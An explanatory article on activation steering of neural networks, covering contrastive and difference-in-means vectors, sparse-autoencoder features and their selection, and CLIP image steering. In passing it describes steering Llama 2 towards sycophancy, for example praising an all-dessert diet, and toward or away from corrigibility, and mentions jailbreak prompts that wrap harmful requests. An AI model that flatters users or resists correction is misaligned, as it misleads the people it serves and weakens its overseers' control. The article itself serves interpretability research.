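# Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Activation Steering of Neural Networks

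## What activation steering is and where a contrast can enter

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs. The network's weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same, so turning the edit off restores the original behaviour. Researchers have applied it mostly to large language models, but also to models that classify images, generate images or control robots. The edit usually adds one vector, called the steering vector, to the network's internal state, and most of the difficulty is in finding a good one.

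In the common method, a researcher runs the network on examples of the wanted behaviour and examples of its opposite, then takes the difference between the two sets of internal states. Some targets, such as fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite, so other methods work without negative examples. Many of these methods still include a comparison, but at a step where it is easier to overlook.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

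A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer for one token. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) set out to steer the small version of GPT-2, in which an activation has 768 numbers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why researchers talk about directions in activation space.

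Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Each module computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes it as a shared communication channel. Apart from some rescaling between layers, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's initial activation plus the updates from all earlier layers.

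This design makes steering simple. A steering vector has as many numbers as an activation, so one can multiply it by the steering strength and add the result to the activation at a chosen layer. The later layers process the sum as if one more component had written to the stream. Papers differ in the token positions where they add the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) adds it at every position after the user's prompt. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope et al., 2023) adds it only at the final token, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) adds it only at a few tokens of the prompt.

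In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user suggests eating nothing but dessert at every meal and asks for the model's opinion. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added at layer 13 of Llama 2 at a strength of 2, the model calls it a great idea. At a strength of −2, it declines to recommend the plan and mentions sugar and fat. Larger strengths have a stronger effect, but past some point they also make the text worse.

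### Concepts as directions

Adding a single vector to a model's activations can change what it says about dessert without affecting its grammar. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the hypothesis's appeal to early word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", so the same gender vector could be used to get from "king" to a point near "queen".

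If the hypothesis holds for a concept, how far an activation extends along the concept's direction (its projection) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the same direction to the activation makes the concept stronger. Adding a steering vector of length one with strength α raises the projection along that vector by exactly α and leaves the projection on every perpendicular direction unchanged. This is true even where the projection is an inexact measure of the concept.

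Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept off activations. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. The activations represented the board linearly, but in terms of "my" and "your" discs rather than the colours a human would try first.

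However, a probe shows that information is present, while steering works only if the network uses that information. Lee and colleagues insist on separating these two claims because only an intervention can test whether the network uses the information. In one well-known intervention, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. When they amplified it, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.

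The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept has its own direction, is false. Some language models lay out the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores token positions in concentric shells. Word-vector arithmetic was also less general than it looked. One popular set of vectors scored 75 per cent on one collection of analogies and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is well defined only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, and Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. So success in steering sentiment at one layer is only weak evidence that steering honesty will work at another. Theory doesn't yet help much in choosing a layer either. The existing proofs concern the last layer of a network, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions and the most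 effective steering somewhere in the middle.

Pushing an activation along one direction can also move it along others. Networks appear to encode many more concepts than an activation has numbers, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis, and that many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the directions for weddings and churches overlap by a tenth, a push of ten units towards weddings is also a push of one unit towards churches. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues warn that it is still a hypothesis and that such neurons can arise without it.

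A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts that are mixed together in a network's activations. It is a small second network that learns, from many unlabelled activations, to rebuild each one from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has an activation level, which measures how strongly it is present for a given token, and a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a feature, one can either add its decoder direction like any other steering vector or clamp the feature, which means fixing its activation level while the network runs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses clamping. Because the SAE learns its dictionary without a steering goal, someone must still choose which features to steer,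 a step called feature selection.

### Contrastive and non-contrastive steering

Contrastive steering uses a direction computed from both positive and negative examples. The positive examples show the target behaviour or concept, and the negative examples lack it or show its opposite. Non-contrastive steering, also called single-sided steering, uses a direction found without negative examples. The distinction concerns the data used to find the direction, so applying a vector at negative strength or using it to suppress something does not make it contrastive.

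The distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive steering also differs from the one between ordinary activations and sparse features, because contrastive methods can use either. Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery and colleagues) uses ordinary activations. It feeds the model pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters, one for the target behaviour and one for its opposite, and averages the differences between their activations. Feature Guided Activation Additions, from *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), also uses positive and negative examples but compares the average activation levels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses an SAE to separate the signal in a contrastively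 derived vector from the noise in the dataset.

Jorgensen and colleagues steer without negative examples. They average the activations of a target dataset, such as a set of fantasy stories, and subtract the average activation over a broad reference dataset, a method they call mean-centring. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) built Visual Sparse Steering (VS2) for image classifiers in *Beyond Interpretability*. VS2 amplifies the SAE features that are already active for an image, and needs no labels or negative images.

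| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary activation space** | Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery and colleagues | Mean-centring, from Jorgensen and colleagues |
| **Sparse features** | Feature Guided Activation Additions, from *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* | VS2, from Chatzoudis and colleagues |

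Mean-centring shares its cell with a quite different method, which finds a vector by gradient descent. Subramani and colleagues start from a random vector, add it to the activations of a frozen GPT-2, and adjust it until the model produces a given target sentence. They use no negative examples or sparse features. Bao and colleagues also note that their vectors can be trained on positive examples alone, by making the desired responses more probable.

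Steering vectors learned by gradient descent can still be contrastive. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes training objectives that compare a winning response with a losing one, so the losing responses serve as negative examples. Subramani and colleagues also use a contrast to change a sentence's sentiment, by averaging the steering vectors of sentences with each sentiment and subtracting one average from the other.

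Steering methods still usually rely on contrast. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) treats the need for contrastive samples as an inherent limitation of existing steering methods, including its own. That is a fair description of the methods it lists, but not of the whole field, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

### Three places where a comparison can enter

The table sorts methods by whether they use negative examples, which doesn't cover every way a method can involve a comparison. A researcher can make a comparison when computing a direction, when choosing a direction or feature from a list of candidates, or when centring activations on a baseline.

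Contrastive Activation Addition uses a contrast to compute the steering vector. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so the question's contribution to the activation largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains should mostly concern the behaviour. An SAE computes its decoder directions without this subtraction. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares the two methods, noting that averaging differences between paired examples yields one vector for one behaviour, while an SAE yields a dictionary of potential steering vectors from which the user must still choose.

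Researchers often use negative examples again when making that choice. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) groups the existing ways of searching it into two types. In automatic interpretation, a stronger language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. The researcher then looks for a description that fits. In contrastive selection, the researcher runs a positive set and a negative or neutral set through the SAE and looks for features that are more active on the positive set.

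The negative set need not contain opposites. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scores features by how much more active they are on text about the target topic than on general reference text. Jørgensen and Hansen use posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature's score for the tag "baseball" rises if it is active on posts with that tag and falls if it is active on posts without it. The posts without the tag serve as negative examples, although nobody collected them for that purpose.

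A feature can also be chosen for steering without a contrast. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) selects the features that are active across a whole batch of source examples, tries each one's decoder direction as a steering vector, and keeps the one that performs best. A feature that is active on nearly all text would also pass the first step, so the trial has to filter out such features, as a negative set otherwise would.

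A feature picked by contrastive selection is hard to classify as contrastive or non-contrastive. Its decoder direction is computed without negative examples, but the researcher would have steered with a different feature without them. Calling such a method non-contrastive is defensible if the label covers only the computation of the direction, but misleading if it covers the whole procedure, so it is best to say which step the label describes.

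Centring is the least noticeable of the three. A language model's activations sit off to one side of the origin, so the average of any set of positive examples contains a large offset unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the reference mean removes this offset. When Jorgensen and colleagues left it in, their vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all pointed most strongly to the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous".

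The reference mean differs from an average of negative examples because nobody selected the broad dataset for lacking the concept, and the dataset may well include some fantasy stories. Both methods still subtract one average from another, but the resulting vector has a different starting point. Subtracting the mean for hateful text from the mean for loving text gives a vector from hate to love, whereas subtracting the reference mean gives one from ordinary text to loving text. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that contrastive methods may also be centring implicitly, because the subtraction cancels any offset common to both sides.

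VS2 uses no negative images, but it too has a baseline. Before its SAE encodes an image's activation, it subtracts a learned centre that lies close to the average activation over the training images. Chatzoudis and colleagues show that amplifying the active features is then equivalent, up to the SAE's reconstruction error, to pushing the activation further from that centre.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

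VS2 steers CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP uses one encoder for images and another for text, and maps both into a shared space. In the versions relevant here, the image encoder is a transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a CLS token that corresponds to no patch. Attention carries information from all the patches into the CLS token, so by the end its activation summarizes the whole image, and VS2 edits this activation.

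CLIP classifies an image by encoding it along with a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a sparrow", and picking the label whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled training images from the dataset in question. Steering moves only the image embedding, and the predicted label changes if a different text embedding becomes the closest.

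CLIP's training is also called contrastive, which causes confusion. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions, adjusting the weights so that matching pairs moved together and mismatched pairs moved apart. In contrastive steering, the contrast is between the examples used to derive a vector for a finished network, whose weights stay the same. VS2 is therefore non-contrastive steering of a contrastively trained model. Chatzoudis and colleagues also study VS2++, a variant that steers contrastively. It retrieves images similar to the input image, then subtracts the average sparse features of those with a different label from the average of those with the same label.

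## How steering vectors are built from positive and negative examples

Most contrastive methods follow the same steps:

1. Write positive and negative examples.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
3. Average the recorded activations on each side.
4. Subtract the negative average from the positive average to get the steering vector.
5. Add the vector, multiplied by the steering strength, at the chosen layer while the model generates new text.

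Building a steering vector this way requires no training. But the subtraction keeps every average difference between the positive and negative examples, including unintended ones, so the choice of examples matters more than the arithmetic.

### From one pair to two unmatched groups

The smallest version uses one prompt on each side. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, named it Activation Addition. If h(p) stands for the activations that the model computes at the chosen layer for a prompt p, the steering vector is

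v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

and the model continues its computation from h + c·v instead of h, where c is the steering strength. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt with spaces, subtract token by token, and add the results to the first tokens of the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

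To make GPT-2-XL angrier, Turner and colleagues subtracted its activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the result at layer 20 with a strength of 10. The added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it modified. Direction matters more than size. At a strength of 1, a random vector of the same length changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but it had little visible effect on the text. Vectors built from a single pair are unreliable. Several, including the one for anger, failed when Turner and colleagues tried them on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

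Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of matched pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(qᵢ, pᵢ) − a(qᵢ, nᵢ)]

Here qᵢ is the question that both prompts in a pair share, pᵢ and nᵢ are the positive and negative answer letters, and a is the activation at the position of the letter. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative prompt with the letter for "no".

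A steering vector built from multiple-choice answers can encode the answer letters as well as the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, whatever the question is about. If the target answer were always A, the vector would include the difference between A and B. Making A the target answer in half the pairs and B in the other half cancels this difference.

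Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by trying all of them. The best was around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. A vector recorded at layer 13 of the smaller model also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply from about layer 17, perhaps because the model has already used the relevant information by then.

Unpaired difference-in-means drops the matching:

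v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative examples. The two groups can differ in size and content. When they are the same size, this formula and the paired one give the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Shuffling the partners would change nothing. Pairing helps only because it forces both sides to contain the same questions.

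*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that "difference of means" has become a loose label for several methods, including one that takes a single pair and subtracts one activation from the other, without averaging. Its own vectors come from about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. Both prompts in a pair use the same template, and the researchers read the activation at the last prompt token.

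### How a confound gets into the vector

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, which measure how warm a reply is, how long it is and how much of it is about food. Real activations do not store each concept in its own number, but the arithmetic is the same. A researcher who wants a warmth vector collects two warm replies and two cold ones, and the warm replies happen to be longer.

| | Warmth | Length | Food |
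|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Warm reply 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Average of warm replies | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cold reply 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cold reply 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of cold replies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Steering vector | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Food cancels out because the positive and negative examples mention it equally on average. Length does not cancel and becomes the largest component of the "warmth" vector. Adding the vector to an activation of (2, 3, 2) gives (6, 8, 2), so the reply becomes longer as well as warmer. Lowering the steering strength shrinks both effects in proportion. More examples of the same kind would make the estimate of this vector more precise but would not remove length from it.

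We can fix this by rewriting each warm reply as a cold one with the same length and topic. The new cold replies have activations of (1, 6, 1) and (1, 8, 3). Both warm-cold pairs now differ by (4, 0, 0), so the steering vector is also (4, 0, 0).

Researchers often build matched pairs from a template. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept, with pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" that differ only in the last word. Its image pairs show the same scene with one property changed.

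Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how a confound affects steering by planting one in the examples. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and skewed the examples so that about 90 per cent came from one topic. Their basic vector was a concept's average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages, so the other concepts served as negatives. The skewed vector pointed mostly towards the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The steering score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306.

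Removing the vector's component along the topic direction brought the score back to 0.583. In the warmth example, this would mean deleting the length component from (4, 5, 0). This correction works only if the researcher can identify the confound and find its direction, so Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than the other concepts' activations, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data.

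Some confounds come from the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If most failures fall in one class, such as contradiction, then "success minus failure" is largely "entailment minus contradiction", and the vector may merely push the model towards one label. Using the same mix of classes among the successes and failures would cancel the label's effect on the vector. Replacing difference-in-means with a principal component did not solve the problem.

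### Principal components and classifiers

Two common alternatives use the same positive and negative activations. One takes the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most. The other trains a linear classifier to separate positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the steering vector.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares the mean and the principal component of the differences between paired positive and negative activations. It considers an idealised case where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same shift, v*. The mean difference is then exactly v*, but the principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary.

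Principal component analysis can miss the direction that separates positive from negative examples. Suppose two warm–cold pairs have differences of (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0), where the first coordinate is warmth and the second is length. Their mean is (4, 0, 0), which is pure warmth. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the first component points entirely along length. Im and Li found something similar in real activations for corrigibility, where the positive and negative examples separated along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

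The classifier comes closer. If its weights start at zero and the groups are the same size, the first step of training gives

w = (η/4N)(Σh₊ − Σh₋)

where η is the learning rate and N is the number of pairs. This points exactly along difference-in-means. Later steps can turn away from it, especially with few examples, because training rewards telling the groups apart and not measuring the shift between them. The length of the weight vector is also unreliable as a measure of the shift. A standard fix rescales it to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction, but in Im and Li's illustration the result was still much too short.

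Im and Li also prove that difference-in-means is optimal in that it gives the vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared error left after moving each negative activation by v towards its positive partner. The derivative with respect to v is the average of 2(v − h₊ + h₋), which is zero when v is the mean difference. This result applies to activations and not to the text that the model produces. It also does not remove confounds, so the optimal vector for the badly chosen warm and cold replies is still (4, 5, 0).

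Im and Li's experiments mostly agree with the theorem. They steered Llama 2 at layer 13 and tested it on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. Difference-in-means beat the other methods on every behaviour. For corrigibility, it raised the average probability of the target answer to 86 per cent, against 79 for the classifier and 64 for the principal component of the differences. But they capped the steering strength at 3, which may have limited the effect of the classifier's shorter vectors. On open-ended questions, the classifier had the larger effect for three of the seven behaviours.

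Adding the difference-in-means vector also lowered the target answer's probability on questions where the model already favoured that answer. This happened for all seven behaviours, and the largest drop was 53 percentage points. Im and Li explain that the vector is fitted to move negative activations to positive ones, and the objective doesn't account for its effect on activations that are already positive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that the formula adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present.

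The ranking does not always hold. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, the principal component of the differences beat their mean on all three models tested, for example by 77 to 60 per cent on Gemma 2. This may be because some examples evoke the behaviour more strongly than others. If the differences are (3, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0), they vary mostly in warmth, so the principal component points in that direction.

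### What the negative examples subtract

The negative examples also affect what the vector represents. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (2023), by LessWrong contributor ojorgensen, treats each activation as a sum of parts. The activation for "Love" is a love component plus the centre, the offset common to all activations, and the activation for "Hate" is a hate component plus the same centre. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the centre, so the vector adds love and removes hate. These are two separate edits unless love and hate are exact opposites on a single axis.

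Activations from neutral text contain the centre and, ideally, little else. Subtracting them from activations for love therefore gives a vector that adds love without changing hate. Someone who wants a story with affectionate characters and a convincing villain would probably prefer this vector. Subtracting a reference mean follows the same idea.

Negative examples can also narrow the concept that a steering vector represents. Activations for sports stories contain components for sport, storytelling and the centre. When ojorgensen subtracted only the centre, the words closest to the result included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suggest an action scene. Subtracting the average activation over stories of many genres instead gave "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". In another example, a fantasy-minus-sports vector steered GPT-2 Small's continuation of a story about a boy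 kicking a football towards a lake with a magical creature. These are single demonstrations, and ojorgensen describes the evidence as anecdotal.

Turner and colleagues report that repeated spaces make the best neutral prompt and that the end-of-text marker works poorly. When they subtracted the activations for a space from those for "weddings", more than 90 per cent of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. When they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "love", the model still insulted the user. But that attempt used layer 10, and the love vector worked best at layer 6, so the failure is weak evidence that "love" needs "hate" as its negative example.

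With more than two classes, the negative examples can come from one other class or from all the others. A happiness vector, for example, could contrast happiness with sadness alone or with every other emotion. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) calls the first a pairwise contrast and the second a one-sided contrast, for features learned by gradient descent. Six emotions allow fifteen pairwise contrasts but only six one-sided ones. A one-sided contrast still needs negative examples, unlike single-sided steering.

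### Where to read the activations

*Where Steering Signals Come From* tests whether steering vectors should be built from activations recorded on text that already shows the target behaviour, such as an answer full of emojis. It covers 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing to answer, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers kept the steering step fixed and varied only the source text and the position at which they read the activations. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

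| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The most effective steering vectors came from activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had begun to answer. Vectors built from answers alone did worst, even though the answers displayed the behaviour. These results use the best layer and strength for each target, which inflates all the scores. When the researchers chose these settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still beat the answer-only average by 20 to 29 percentage points.

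The researchers' explanation is that steering works best with activations from just before the model produces the behaviour. Tasks such as giving a word's antonym allow a cleaner test of this, because the task is finished once the answer appears. Vectors read just before the antonym steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. Long answers in a given style are less clear-cut, because halfway through an emoji-heavy answer the model is still about to write more emojis. That would explain why averaging over a prompt and its answer works fairly well for styles. When the researchers removed the component that these averaged vectors shared with the direction found before the answer, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

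Contrastive Activation Addition takes activations at the answer letter, which seems to be on the wrong side of this boundary. But Panickssery and colleagues observed that the model usually then justifies the letter it was given, so the letter may also mark the start of the behaviour.

Activations read before an answer still contain information unrelated to the target, such as the user's question and the opening words of the reply. Tail subtraction removes some of this by using a negative prompt that repeats the end of the full prompt. For the target "dog", the full prompt contains an instruction to write about dogs, some examples, a new question and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The negative prompt contains only that last question and unfinished reply. Because this wording is identical in both prompts, more of the irrelevant information cancels than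 with ordinary negatives, which match the positives in format but not in wording. With difference-in-means, ordinary negatives raised success on Gemma 2 from 29 to 60 per cent, and tail subtraction raised it to 86 per cent. On Llama 3.1, the corresponding figures were 17, 35 and 55 per cent.

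## How sparse features are learned, chosen and used for steering

A contrastive vector is computed for a chosen goal, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions first, and the user then searches them for one that fits the goal.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those levels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In their version, the level of feature i for an activation x is

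fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and b₀ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features and so favours solutions in which few are active. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every level and doubling every decoder direction.

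This loss needs no labels or negative examples, because the SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, an activation recorded while the model reads text. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the activations' total squared distance from their mean, was therefore at most 0.35. The training data contained only text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge.

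### JumpReLU and top-k

The L1 penalty also makes active features too weak. Suppose only one feature is active, its decoder direction has length one, and its correct activation is a. Training then minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the learned activation. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this shrinkage by replacing ReLU with a rule called JumpReLU. It gives each feature a threshold θ. If the encoder's raw output, wᵢ · x + bᵢ, is above the threshold, it passes through unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero. A top-k SAE instead keeps the k largest raw outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. Here is what each rule does to the same four raw outputs:

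| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | −1 |
| ReLU | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the 0.4 is noise, a ReLU SAE can remove it only by lowering feature C's offset, which also weakens C on tokens where it really is present. JumpReLU removes the noise without weakening strong activations. It also lets the number of active features vary from token to token. Top-k fixes that number, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

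JumpReLU SAEs use a different penalty, λ times the number of active features. This count does not depend on how strong the features are, so it causes no shrinkage. But it changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it directly to set the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from raw outputs just above or below a threshold. Training then raises the threshold as long as dropping these borderline activations adds less than λ to the reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as top-k SAEs with the same number of active features. Randomly chosen features from the two types were about equally easy to interpret.

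### Choosing a feature

The quickest way to find a feature is to search the labels written by language models, which the website Neuronpedia publishes for several open SAEs. Templeton and colleagues checked the interpretations of four features by asking Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for an irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the interpretations well, but weak ones matched less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They chose these four features because their interpretations were straightforward, so the test doesn't measure how good a typical label is.

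Some features don't fit any short label. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* describes a feature in a small Gemma model that activates on text about a legal breach, Gaelic festivals and spectroscopic coverage. A label that mentioned only the festivals would be misleading for the feature's other activations.

Another approach is to run positive text through the SAE and see which features activate. Templeton and colleagues found some features this way, using only one or two positive examples. They also tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in each one.

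This search also returns features that are active on almost any text, but they are rare. In SAEs with 131,000 features, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06 per cent, or about 80 features, were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Counting how often each feature is active on general text is enough to remove them, though this is itself a mild comparison with a reference dataset. Scoring features on positive and negative sets is a stricter filter, and several hybrid methods are built on it.

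Even a strict filter can select features for superficial reasons. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) examined features that other researchers had used to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's refusals. Those researchers had selected the features by comparing wrapped requests with bare ones. Lin and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each feature's activation was spread over the preceding tokens. Most of the features that worked best tracked position in the prompt rather than harmful intent.

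The remaining option is to steer with each candidate and look at the output. This directly tests whether the feature is useful, but it doesn't show what it represents. Lin and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes a model go back and check its reasoning. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely.

### Input features and output features

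Labels and positive text describe when a feature is active, but steering depends on the effect of amplifying it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes.

Their output score measures this effect as follows:

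1. Convert the feature's decoder direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the same matrix that the model applies to its final activation. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
2. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified.
3. Among the 20 tokens, find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. Call its rank r and its probability p.
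4. Compute P = (1 − r/|V|) p, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
5. Subtract the value of P without amplification.

Because vocabularies are so large, the rank term is close to 1 for any likely token, and the score is roughly the probability that the next token is the one the feature promotes most. For the input score, Arad and colleagues take the token in each text on which the feature is most active and compute the share of these tokens that are among the same 20.

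One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. At a high steering strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

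Few features score highly on both measures. Amplifying those that do often produces words that tend to accompany the feature's top token. For example, when a feature whose top token was "contact" was amplified, the model kept writing "lenses".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, steered with each feature, and counted how many of the feature's 20 associated tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not change the average. Part of the gain from selecting by output score is expected, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

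AxBench is a more independent test. It uses a language model to rate the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including a named concept, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE result originally published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
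| Rerun, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, measured against the originally published result. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a poorly scoring feature also removed its concept from the average. Steering towards that concept would still require another feature.

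The output score also adds less when the features are already well chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and used the output score as an extra filter. Removing this filter made steering only modestly worse.

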